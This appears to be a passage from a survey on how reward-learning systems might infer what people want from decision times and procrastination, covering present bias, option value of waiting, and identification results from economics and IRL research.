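Inverse reinforcement learning for Bayesian stopping problems, the approach of the 2025 work on passive stochastic optimisation from the first section, can also put bounds on the cost of deliberation. Suppose a mistake costs £10 in one situation and £20 in another, and the same person makes mistakes 10 percent of the time in the first and 5 percent in the second. If they are behaving optimally, the extra care they took in the second situation must cost at least £0.50, because it would have reduced their expected losses in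 the first by that much and they did not take it. It must cost at most £1, because that is how much it reduced their expected losses in the second. The range narrows as the analyst observes more situations. The method works without measuring how long decisions take, but only if the person deliberates optimally and the analyst knows the penalties.

If the household doesn't know how far apart the tariffs are, taking a long time to decide suggests that they are close, and the household may sensibly settle for less evidence as time passes. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan describe earlier work by Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki, who showed that if the boundary falls over time, so does the accuracy of choices. In that case, a learner should trust slow choices less than fast ones.

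### Why a slow choice is hard to interpret

A slow choice may mean that the options are nearly equal in value, or that the person is cautious. Among the 42 people in one dataset that Li and colleagues used, the estimated boundary, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing, ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. For two equally good options, the most cautious person would take about 12 times as long on average as the least cautious. A learner that assumed the same boundary for everyone would mistake much of this variation in caution for differences in preference.

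High stakes have the same effect. In the tariff calculation, with a drift of 1, making mistakes about five and a half times as costly raises the best boundary from 1 to 2 and the mean time from 0.76 to 1.93. A learner that kept the boundary at 1 would predict a mean time of only 1 even for two equally good options, so it would infer that the household hardly cared which tariff it got. Higher stakes can also raise the drift by widening the gap between the options, and decisions could then be faster or slower overall.

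Like the power logit, the model treats choosing between two identical cans of Coke as the hardest kind of choice. The drift is zero, so the model predicts that this choice will take longer than any other. A drift near zero fits both a person who is indifferent and one who is torn between price and greenness, so decision time does not replace the small-improvement test.

Distraction is harder to deal with because it makes the recorded time wrong. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. Researchers already discard extreme response times. For instance, the main analysis of the film experiment excluded those over 10 seconds.

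All this makes it unsafe to apply these models to a form that has sat unsigned on a desk for ten days. Someone who takes ten days to sign may have thought about the tariffs for only six minutes. The rest of the delay depends on things these models leave out, such as how often the person remembers the form, whether they keep postponing a task they intend to do, and whether they are waiting for better terms. If a learner put ten days into the formula for m/a instead of the two seconds typical of a film choice, it would infer a preference some 400,000 times weaker. A designer who wants to use decision times should record how long the person actually spent looking at the tariffs, compare that with the same person's times on similar choices, and use a different model for the rest of the delay.

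## What does procrastination reveal about what a person wants?

A household can choose a cheaper tariff in six minutes and still leave the form on the desk for ten days because signing it means finding a meter number. The household wants the tariff but is avoiding the paperwork. Scientific American's *Procrastinating Again?* describes a lawyer who spent 40 hours putting off a task that would have taken about two minutes.

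According to *The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007), people procrastinate when they choose to put off something they meant to do, even though they expect the delay to cost them. By this definition, anyone who procrastinates wants the task done. A reward learner observes only the delay, so it must infer whether the person ever intended to act.

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, object that Steel's definition leaves out other harmful delays. They distinguish three types: sticking to a planned delay that leaves too little time, putting a task off past the time one meant to do it, and losing days by never settling on a time. Steel's definition covers only the second. In the other two cases a person can want the result just as much without breaking a plan, so a learner that infers goals only from broken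 plans will miss some.

### Present bias

Ask people in February whether they would prefer seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April, and nearly everyone will choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April, most would rather put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, use this example to introduce present bias, and they model it with a formula that economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

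U = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad the present period is, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the periods after it. The long-run factor δ is the ordinary discount factor, written γ in earlier sections. The new parameter β shrinks everything that does not happen now. When β is 1, the formula is plain exponential discounting. When β is 0.5, a cost that falls later counts half as much as one that falls now, while the trade-off between two future dates depends only on δ. (The softmax rule has its own, unrelated β. From here on, β means present bias, and the softmax parameter stays at 1.)

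Exponential discounting alone cannot explain procrastination. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded over a year, that daily rate would make today matter about 40 times as much as the same day next year, and nobody is that impatient. Any noticeable impatience from one day to the next therefore suggests that people give special weight to the present.

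The model's predictions also depend on whether people foresee their own present bias. Naive people do not, so they believe that next week they will act on the plan they make today. Sophisticated people know that next week they will be just as tempted to wait.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example is a work report that someone must write on one of the next four Saturdays. Writing it means missing that week's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing the report rises from 3 on the first Saturday to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they write it, so it does not affect the timing. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

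An unbiased person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses only the mediocre film. A person with present bias compares the full cost of acting now with half the cost of acting later:

| Saturday | Cost now | Later cost a naive person expects, halved | Later cost a sophisticated person expects, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (in week 2) | 2.5 (in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (in week 3) | 6.5 (in week 4) |
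| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (in week 4) | 6.5 (in week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | no choice left | no choice left |

The naive person waits three times, each time expecting to write the report the following Saturday, and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person reasons backwards. They know they would choose to wait on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second would mean writing the report on the fourth. Since 5 is less than 6.5, they write it on the second. On the first Saturday they know they will do this, so they see the film.

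Now suppose a learner that assumes no bias observes the naive person. If it is not told how much the person likes each film, it will infer that they skipped the one they cared about least, and so rank their favourite last. If it is given the value of the films but not of the report, it has to infer that the report is worth at least 10 units more when written in week four than in week one.

A learner that knows all the costs and rewards but assumes the person is unbiased can explain the delays only as noise. Under the softmax rule, an unbiased person would wait three times with a probability of about 1 in 26,000. Someone tossing a coin each week would do so with a probability of 1 in 8, so a learner that can adjust the noise will infer that the person chooses at random and will then learn almost nothing from the rest of their behaviour. A naive person with a β of 0.5 would wait three times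 with a probability of 37 percent. Allowing for bias therefore makes the delays nearly 10,000 times more likely than under the original softmax rule, but only because the learner already knows the costs. It is harder to establish whether the learner could infer the bias from timing without knowing them.

Prompt action can mislead a learner too. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper would be worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sport they would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. An unbiased person chooses Saturday, the best day. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.5 foresees that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. A learner that assumes this person is unbiased would underestimate how much they care about the paper's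 quality.

### A mild bias and a distant deadline

A β of 0.5 is severe, but a naive person can lose a great deal with a much milder bias. Suppose the household finds the tariff paperwork as unpleasant as losing £18, the new tariff would save £1 a day for a year, β is 0.9 and δ is 1. Signing today feels like losing £18. Signing tomorrow means the same paperwork plus a lost pound, which today feels like losing 0.9 × £19, or £17.10, so the household waits. It makes the same comparison each day until too little of the year is left for signing to be worth the trouble, and so gives up the year's £365 saving to avoid £18 of paperwork. A sophisticated household with the same bias would sign by the second day, because a two-day delay would already feel at least as bad as signing at once.

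An unbiased household would refuse to sign on the first day only if the paperwork were worse than losing £365. A learner given the savings and assuming no bias would therefore overestimate the household's dislike of paperwork by a factor of at least 20. Present bias is one possible explanation for the implausibly large switching costs that economists once estimated for pensions.

When the cost of acting also rises with each delay, the losses can grow much faster. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) study planners who discount every step except the next one by β, starting from the economist George Akerlof's story of someone who keeps putting off sending a parcel. They prove that decisions with this structure are the worst case, in which each postponement can multiply the final cost by up to 1/β, relative to the lowest possible cost. With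 a β of 0.5, three postponements can therefore multiply the cost by eight, compared with 4.3 in the film example.

The length of time a learner treats as one decision also affects its estimate. In their 2015 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that monthly data may combine 30 daily decisions, each slightly biased. In the tariff example, if the learner treats a month as one decision, waiting means losing £30, so the household will wait only if β × £48 is less than £18. That requires a β below 0.375, although the true value is 0.9. The learner would then badly overestimate the household's impatience in any choice that did involve waiting a month.

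### Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers a person's biases along with their preferences. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. These people discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts 1/(1 + kd) as much as an immediate one. If each step is a day and k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. But the same person would rather wait for $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, than take $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23.

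Each candidate explanation specifies how much the person values each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are unbiased, naive or sophisticated. The learner applies Bayesian inference to these combinations, whereas standard IRL applies it only to rewards. Each restaurant provides one reward on arrival and a second one time step later, so a donut can be tempting now and disappointing afterwards.

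One simulated person sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Someone who wanted a donut from the start would have gone to an identical shop nearer the starting point. The learner infers that the person is either very noisy or naive, meaning they didn't expect to give in to temptation. If they are naive, they must value the cafe slightly more than the donut. They would not have set off towards the cafe if they valued it less, and they would have walked past the donut shop if they valued the cafe much more. Another person reaches the cafe by a long detour that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated person would if they expected to give in.

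In the most striking case, the learner sees the same person eat at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after taking the detour. A learner that assumes people are time-consistent infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which allows for time inconsistency, assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and a higher one if its prior gives less weight to very noisy behaviour. The detour is strong evidence because someone who preferred donuts would have had no reason to take a longer route to avoid the shop.

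Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with people's judgements:

- In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the single routes after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or took steps to avoid it.
- In the second, 71 people saw one route without that background and wrote their own explanations. Mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation, both in their answers and in the model.
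- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 percent, give or take 7 points, thought the person preferred the cafe.

The third result is compatible with an even split, and 0.59 is not far from even either. The learner's advantage is that its inferences remain uncertain when the simpler learner's are confident and probably wrong. Agreement with human observers shows that an explanation is plausible, but there was no real diner to confirm it. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

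### When help makes things worse

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, explains inconsistent choices differently, with two sets of rewards in one person. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. For a dieter, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. System 2 makes the choice but pays a price for overriding system 1:

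value of an option = system 2's reward − ψ × (system 1's reward from its favourite − system 1's reward from this option)

The number ψ measures how hard self-control is. The donut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. When the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both systems discount the result, but system 1 does so more. With Peysakhovich's discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit rises to 3.3. A dieter whose ψ is 3 will therefore eat a donut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

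Peysakhovich simulated such dieters on a grid with one donut and one smoothie. Those who started far from the donut kept well away from it, but those who started next to it ate it. Standard IRL received 50 routes from every starting square and the true discount factors, but still inferred that the dieters liked donuts, because nothing else in its model could explain why those who started nearby ate them. An assistant that relied on this result would bring a donut to someone who would have been better off with nothing.

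Learners with the correct two-system model recovered both sets of rewards well. The effect of getting the model's details wrong was less predictable. Peysakhovich simulated two kinds of dieter, one whose system 1 correctly anticipated that system 2 would overrule it later and one whose system 1 did not. A learner that assumed system 1 anticipated this ranked the options correctly for both kinds, but a learner that assumed it did not was wrong about the dieters whose system 1 did. The result is more a warning about standard IRL than a measurement of people, since the simulated dieters follow the model exactly. Peysakhovich also treats system 2's reward as what the person truly wants, which others might dispute.

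### Effort that looks smaller from a distance

People can also put things off without being impatient for rewards. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, propose that a delay makes effort look much smaller and rewards only slightly smaller. In their model, doing a task in d days has a net value of:

R/(1 + k_R × d) − E/(1 + k_E × d)

In this model, a person discounts reward and effort at different rates. Suppose filling in a form has a reward of 10 and takes 6 units of effort, and the person discounts reward at 0.01 a day and effort at 0.1. Doing it today is worth 4, and doing it tomorrow looks worth 4.4. The best date appears to be day 19, at 6.3, but when day 19 arrives, the best date has moved another 19 days away. The model therefore explains why people postpone even tasks that pay off at once. A single discount rate can't explain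 this, because a worthwhile task would always look best today.

To test it, Le Bouc and Pessiglione first measured how 43 people discounted rewards and efforts. The participants then chose between doing a task immediately for an immediate reward and postponing both until the next day. They also took home ten administrative forms, such as a passport renewal, and had 30 days to return them to be paid for the study. (Everyone was paid in the end.) People who discounted effort steeply chose "tomorrow" more often and took longer to return the forms. How steeply they discounted rewards made no significant difference to either.

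A model in which people decided each day whether to complete the forms fitted their delays much better than one in which they picked a date at the start and kept to it. But the correlation between predicted and actual delays was only 0.29, and Le Bouc and Pessiglione say their sample may be too small to capture the full variety of procrastination. They also assumed that everyone thought about the forms once a day, but suspect that many forgot them for a while. The analysis of delays excluded the six people who never returned the forms, whom a reward learner would most easily misread.

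In the main experiment, participants could do the task at any time before a deadline, and they preferred later deadlines. But eight pilot participants, who had to do the task on an exact date, showed no preference for later dates. A later deadline gives people more freedom to choose when to do the task, so part of what looks like discounted effort may be the value of that freedom.

### One semester, several reasons for a late start

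Chebolu and Dayan looked for their three types of delay in records of 173 psychology students, who had to take part in at least seven hours of experiments over a 16-week semester. Some finished early, some worked steadily, and others did almost everything near the deadline. The researchers simulated students with different reasons for waiting and compared the results with these patterns.

The first kind of simulated student discounts exponentially and feels the reward only when the grades arrive at the end of the semester. Working early does not bring the reward forward, so the student does best to leave the effort until late. When Chebolu and Dayan instead let students feel the reward as soon as they completed seven hours, discounting made them hurry. Similarly, the exponential discounter in the earlier result signs the tariff form at once or never because signing earlier brings the savings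 forward.

The second kind of procrastinator discounts effort more steeply than reward. At the start, the best plan is to begin in week two, but by week two it is to begin in week four, and so on until the deadline. These repeated delays disappeared when each unit of work earned a larger reward, so under this mechanism a delay is some evidence that the reward is modest compared with the effort.

The third kind of student is waiting for an interesting experiment to come up and has not committed to any date. This student does not discount the future at all. Adding discounting removed the delay, because an impatient student takes the dull experiment available now. A learner that equates delay with impatience would wrongly infer that this student is impatient.

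A late start can reflect confidence as well as reluctance. Chebolu and Dayan use "efficacy" for the chance that a planned unit of work gets done. A student with high efficacy can safely start later, and some students said they had waited because they expected to finish quickly.

The simulations reproduce the shapes of the students' records, but Chebolu and Dayan did not fit them to individuals, and several mechanisms can produce the same shape. *Now or later* fits a reinforcement learning model to students' work in this kind of task. Discounting, effort and efficacy were all important in explaining the students' delays. The inferred discount factors also correlated with the students' reports of impulsiveness and procrastination, and with their choices between sums of money at different dates. A learner could therefore get useful information about a person's impatience from their other choices,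 instead of estimating everything from one delay.

*Examining Procrastination Across Multiple Goal Stages* (Steel, Svartdal and colleagues, 2018) compared what students intended to do with what they did. It followed 171 students through a 15-week course with 77 assignments. Halfway through, 90 of them stated how much work they planned to do in each of the next two weeks. Procrastinators planned to do as much as other students or slightly more, but they did less than they had planned, and the gap was wider in the second week. Students' ratings of their own procrastination explained 5 percent of the variation in quizzes completed in the first week, and 30 percent in the second, beyond what their intentions explained. However, students gave these ratings at the end of the course, when they already knew how much they had done.

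The delays also bothered the students. Self-rated procrastination in the course explained an extra 5 percent of the variation in final exam scores, after allowing for ability and conscientiousness, but an extra 32 percent of the variation in how satisfied students were with their expected grade. Actual delay in completing assignments correlated at 0.61 with how often students said they had put off work more than was reasonable, so in this course delay was a fair sign that the student didn't want to delay. Steel and colleagues note that procrastination is very common in self-paced courses like this one, so an inverse reinforcement learner should not assume the same correlation for people who leave a tariff form unsigned.

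### Signs of an intended goal

A learner needs separate estimates of how much a person wants a task done and how much they dislike doing it. Steel's 2007 review pooled 691 correlations and found that unpleasant tasks, delayed consequences, low confidence and impulsiveness were among the strongest predictors of procrastination. A long postponement is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't want the task done when the task is tedious and its benefits are distant. It is stronger evidence when the task is easy and the benefit is immediate, but still not conclusive, since people also put off redeeming gift vouchers.

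Choices about the future reveal more about what a person wants than today's refusal does. If the household in the tariff example could decide now whether to sign in 30 days, both the paperwork and the savings would lie in the future. Signing would be worth 0.9 × (£335 − £18), so the household would say yes, whereas one that did not want the tariff would say no. The answer shows what the person wants when the choice is still some way off, but not whether that wish should outweigh their daily reluctance.

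A learner can also learn from how a person responds to a small reduction in effort. If an assistant fills in half the form and cuts the cost of the paperwork from £18 to £8, waiting a day feels like it costs 0.9 × £9, or £8.10. That is more than the £8 cost of acting today, so the naive household signs immediately. If the household's real objection were worth more than £365, as the unbiased learner inferred, saving it £10 of effort would make no difference. A person with a weak goal can also act after a small change if they were close to indifferent, so this test is most useful when the learner already knows that a lot is at stake.

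A person's behavior near a deadline can sometimes show whether they want the result. According to the pattern fitted to data from Steel and colleagues' course, the most extreme procrastinators completed more than nine assignments on the final day. Someone with little interest in the result has less reason to rush, and may let an optional deadline pass. But someone who wants the result may also miss the deadline because they forgot, or because they planned to start late and misjudged the work.

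Steps that take effort, such as making a detour to avoid temptation or completing the first stage of a project, even one later abandoned, are stronger evidence of what a person wants than a stated intention. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) shows that naive people may put effort into starting a project and never finish it, especially when the later stages take more effort. A half-completed tariff application therefore suggests that the household wanted to switch, at least when it started, even if it has not touched the form since.

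People may also limit their own freedom to delay. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found a robust demand for self-imposed deadlines among students with tasks that required effort. Such a deadline is good evidence that the person wants the task done, but weaker evidence about why they delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) caution that people sometimes make commitments for reasons unrelated to present bias. Accurate predictions of one's own behaviour also don't prove that one understands this bias. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, show that people who underestimate their present bias can attribute its effects to other causes and eventually predict their own behaviour well.

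A learner can infer much less from a person turning down a deadline than from their accepting one. Someone who cares little about the task has no use for a deadline, but a naive person who badly wants the task done may also refuse one because they expect to do it tomorrow anyway.

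## Can timing alone separate procrastination from sensible waiting?

A household that files a form on the last possible day may have procrastinated, or it may have been waiting for a quiet evening. When a task is easier on some days than others, someone who waits may get to do it on an easier day. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open, in case better terms or information arrive, the option value of waiting. A reward learner that leaves this out can mistake ordinary patience for bias or dislike. Even if the learner includes it, timing alone can't show how much of a delay is due to bias, because many combinations of bias and changing difficulty produce the same delays.

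### Three days to file a tax return

Suppose a household must file a tax return within three days, and the effort depends on how busy the day is. Each morning it learns how much effort filing would take that day, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the day before. The household is patient and unbiased, and wants to minimize its expected effort.

On day three the household has to file whatever the cost, which is 0.5 on average. On day two it therefore files only if the cost is below 0.5. Half the time it files, at an average cost of 0.25, and half the time it waits, with an expected cost of 0.5, so its expected cost from day two onwards is 0.375. On day one it files only if the cost is below 0.375, so waiting is sensible even at a cost of 0.45, which is below average. Before the household sees the first day's cost, its expected cost is about 0.305, compared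 with 0.5 if it had to file at once. The freedom to wait is therefore worth about 0.195.

Households like this one file on day one 37.5 percent of the time. Of those that wait, half file on day two and the rest on day three. The share of remaining households that file rises each day, although nobody is procrastinating.

Now suppose the household is present-biased, with a β of 0.8, and sophisticated. On day two, waiting feels like a cost of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it files only if that day's cost is below 0.4. On day one it foresees this and expects a cost of 0.38 if it waits. That feels like 0.304, which becomes its day-one threshold. A naive household with the same bias has a day-one threshold of 0.3, so sophistication makes almost no difference to timing.

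If we knew that costs were spread evenly, the completion rates of enough similar households would reveal the bias. But an observer usually sees only when people file. Other costs can make an unbiased household behave exactly like the biased one, or a heavily biased household behave exactly like the unbiased one:

| Household | Possible costs | Files on day one | Files on day two if it waited |
|---|---|---|---|
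| Unbiased | Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 37.5% | 50% |
| Sophisticated, β of 0.8 | Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 30.4% | 40% |
| Unbiased | 0 (30.4% chance), 0.5 (9.6%) or 1 (60%) | 30.4% | 40% |
| β of 0.5, naive or sophisticated | 0 (37.5% chance), 0.2 (12.5%) or 1 (50%) | 37.5% | 50% |

In the third row, the average cost is 0.648, so on day two the household files if the cost is 0 or 0.5. On day one it expects a cost of 0.437 if it waits, so it files only if the cost is 0.

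### Any degree of bias can fit

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) proves that this problem is general. In its model, a person has a fixed number of days to complete a task and incurs a penalty for missing the deadline, unless the task is compulsory and must be done by then. Each day's payoff is drawn independently from the same distribution, which the person knows and the analyst does not. The person never forgets the task, and the analyst knows the exact probability of completion on every day, which is much more than real analysts know.

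They first show that the completion rate among people who have not yet finished never falls as the deadline approaches. Each passing day leaves fewer chances of a convenient day, so waiting becomes less attractive. This holds for any β, any long-run discount factor δ and any degree of naivety. A last-minute rush is therefore poor evidence of procrastination, although some earlier researchers classified people who chose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

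They then prove the converse. For any β and δ, and any completion rates strictly between 0 and 1 that never fall, some distribution of payoffs produces exactly those rates for a sophisticated person. The same is true of a fully naive person if δ is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty. Completion times therefore cannot identify β or δ without further assumptions about the payoffs. Knowing that δ is 1 does not help the analyst identify a sophisticated person's β.

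A person acts when today's cost is below the perceived cost of waiting. A lower β reduces that perceived cost, but a different set of possible costs can cancel the change. For sophisticated people, Heidhues and Strack place one possible payoff at each day's cutoff and give it a probability equal to the rise in the completion rate from that day to the next. The third row of the table has a similar structure, since the 9.6 percent chance of a middling cost is the gap between 30.4 and 40 percent. The cutoffs also depend on the payoffs, but with this construction, solving a set of linear equations gives both.

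Knowing the mean and variance of the costs does not rule out an unbiased explanation either, if the task is compulsory or the penalty is unknown. A patient, unbiased person makes the same choices if every cost rises by the same amount or if all costs double. With the third row's probabilities, costs of about 0.09, 0.41 and 0.72 have the same mean and variance as the even spread, and an unbiased household facing them still files exactly like the one with a β of 0.8.

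The problem also appears when costs follow a smooth distribution instead of taking only three values. Heidhues and Strack compare two people who have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is unbiased and the other is sophisticated with a β of 0.8, and each faces costs from a lognormal distribution, which is bell-like with a long upper tail. The biased person's costs have a lower median (about 1.6, compared with 2.7) but vary more. The two completion rates differ by no more than half a percentage point in every period, and both are about 73 percent on the last day. A learner that picks the wrong explanation will be wrong about both the bias and how much of a nuisance the task usually is.

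### The assumed distribution decides the answer

Analysts usually get round this problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack test how much the choice of shape matters in a five-day version of the tax problem. They change the units so that the payoff from completing the task averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which makes completion a gain as often as a loss. The true person is unbiased and the true distribution is even. The analyst knows the mean, the standard deviation, δ and the exact completion rates, but has to guess the shape:

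| Assumed shape of the payoff distribution | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Uniform, meaning evenly spread (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63–0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56–0.57 |

The ranges cover naive and sophisticated versions fitted by least squares. The mistake would be hard to detect from the fit, because the normal distribution reproduces the completion rates almost perfectly. More data may not help, since in a variant where the person really is naive with a β of 0.9, the estimates become less accurate as the number of periods grows.

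The logistic row matters most for reward learning because, if payoffs follow a logistic distribution, the chance that today's payoff exceeds the value of waiting is exactly the softmax probability of acting. Here the softmax parameter would be about 1.81. But a model of waiting also has to specify what the person expects to happen later, and economists usually do this differently from machine-learning researchers.

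In the economists' version, the random shocks are real changes in how attractive each option is. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025), for example, uses this version. People know they can take advantage of good shocks later, which makes waiting more valuable. If the shocks average zero, this version matches the logistic row exactly. The usual IRL version, which Skalse and Abate set out, adds noise only to the choice. It calculates the value of waiting as if the person will choose without noise from then on, so the chance of a good shock later adds nothing to that value.

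The difference is large in the five-day example:

| Day | True person, unbiased | Economists' softmax, unbiased | IRL softmax, unbiased | Economists' softmax, β of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 33% | 50% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The economists' version predicts that an unbiased person will complete the task with probability one over the number of days left. The logistic distribution has longer tails than the even one, so it is worth holding out longer for a very good day. The actual person acts sooner than predicted, so the analyst concludes that they are too impatient to wait for a larger gain and estimates their β at 0.76, even though they are unbiased.

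The IRL version cannot explain the rising rates. With the softmax parameter at 1, waiting would have to seem about one unit better than acting to fit the 26 percent on day one, but no better by day four. A learner with a fixed reward for waiting would get at least one of those days wrong.

### When the rewards are unknown too

Heidhues and Strack consider one task with a deadline. In their December 2024 work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate ask more broadly whether a learner that knows exactly how someone discounts the future can recover that person's rewards well enough to work out what they would do if they discounted differently. They conclude that in general it cannot, even with unlimited data.

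In their main example, someone can join a gym or go home, and after joining they can exercise or go home. Joining has a reward of −1. Exercising has a reward of −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically, so rewards one and two steps away count for a half and a third of their full value. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so a naive person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins.

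A learner that sees many such naive people might infer that they want to exercise and fail to follow through. But suppose joining were pleasant in itself, with a reward of 1, while exercising had a reward of -1.5 and benefits worth only 1. Joining would still be worth 1 more than going home, and exercising would still be worth 1 less than leaving the gym, so behaviour under the softmax rule would be identical. With no discounting, however, someone with the original rewards should exercise, for a total of 13, while someone with the new rewards should join and then go home. An assistant therefore could not tell from behaviour alone whether encouraging these people to exercise would serve their long-term interests.

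Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment they consider. It arises whenever the person's actions can affect which state comes next and the person discounts the next step differently from the exponential discounter the learner compares them to. The proofs cover problems that end after a limited number of steps. They also treat one environment at a time, so observing the same person in several environments could narrow the possibilities.

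*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops even the assumption that the learner knows how people make decisions. It models a person as a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If the planner is free to vary, any reward can explain any behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

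One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. At least three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For the unsigned tariff form, they would be:

- The household wants nothing, and this is just how it behaves.
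- The household wants exactly what it does at every moment, so each unsigned day is a success.
- The household wants the opposite of everything it does, and always chooses the worst option.

One sensible explanation is that the household wants the cheaper tariff but procrastinates. If we reverse every reward in that explanation and assume a planner that works against the rewards, we get a second explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is hardly more complicated. A learner therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether the household wants the cheaper tariff or wants to avoid it.

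Their claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. In practice, nobody builds a reward learner that considers every possible planner. Heidhues and Strack's result is in some ways more worrying for a designer, because the ambiguity remains even when the person follows a standard psychological model with only a few parameters.

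Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's irrationality, so they presumably share some of them. One such assumption, that hardly anyone wants to pay a late fee, would help separate procrastination from sensible waiting.

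### What to collect besides completion times

Heidhues and Strack show that it can help to know how much people would pay to be rid of a task. At the end of each day, an assistant could ask the household how much it would pay right then for someone else to file the return. That amount should rise quickly as the deadline approaches if the household has been waiting for a day when filing is easy, and more slowly if it has been putting off a job that is about equally unpleasant every day.

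In the three-day example, the household with a β of 0.8 would pay up to 0.304 after day one and 0.4 after day two. The unbiased household with costs of 0, 0.5 or 1 would pay up to 0.437 and 0.648, so the prices distinguish the two. But an unbiased household with costs of 0.1, 0.35 or 0.56, with the same probabilities as before, would file at the same rates as the biased household and pay the same prices.

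Three days is therefore not enough, and five may not be either. In Heidhues and Strack's five-day example, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits an unbiased person's completion rates and prices, even if the analyst knows δ. With 20 days, the data determine β quite precisely if δ is known, but they cannot rule out a β of 0.84 if it is not. These calculations assume that the person is sophisticated and reports every price exactly.

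Demand for commitment, such as paying to remove a future option, can be stronger evidence. Within the standard model of present bias, someone who pays only to restrict their own later choices must expect to be tempted. But the lack of such demand proves little. Heidhues and Strack show that when costs come from the same distribution each day, nobody wants an earlier deadline, not even a sophisticated person with a strong bias. Before day one, the household with a β of 0.8 expects a cost of 0.311 with three days, 0.38 with two and 0.5 with one, so the extra chances of a low-cost day are worth more to it than the discipline of an earlier deadline.

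This makes the students in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment more informative, because they did ask for deadlines. Their costs probably did not follow the simple daily pattern in which nobody would want one. The deadlines did not raise completion rates. Present bias was widespread, but the biased students procrastinated only when they had a single task and controlled themselves when they had repeated tasks. A student's bias in one setting therefore may not predict their delays in another.

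Setting several deadlines for the same task may still not separate procrastination from sensible waiting. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulate a task with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and an extra penalty for missing each one. Heidhues and Strack's proof does not cover this case, because completion drops after each deadline and then rises again. Even so, an unbiased person whose costs range up to about 1,485 and a naive person with a β of 0.8 whose costs range up to about 1,090 have nearly identical completion rates. An analyst with enough data could tell them apart, but only by relying on the assumed shape of the cost distribution.

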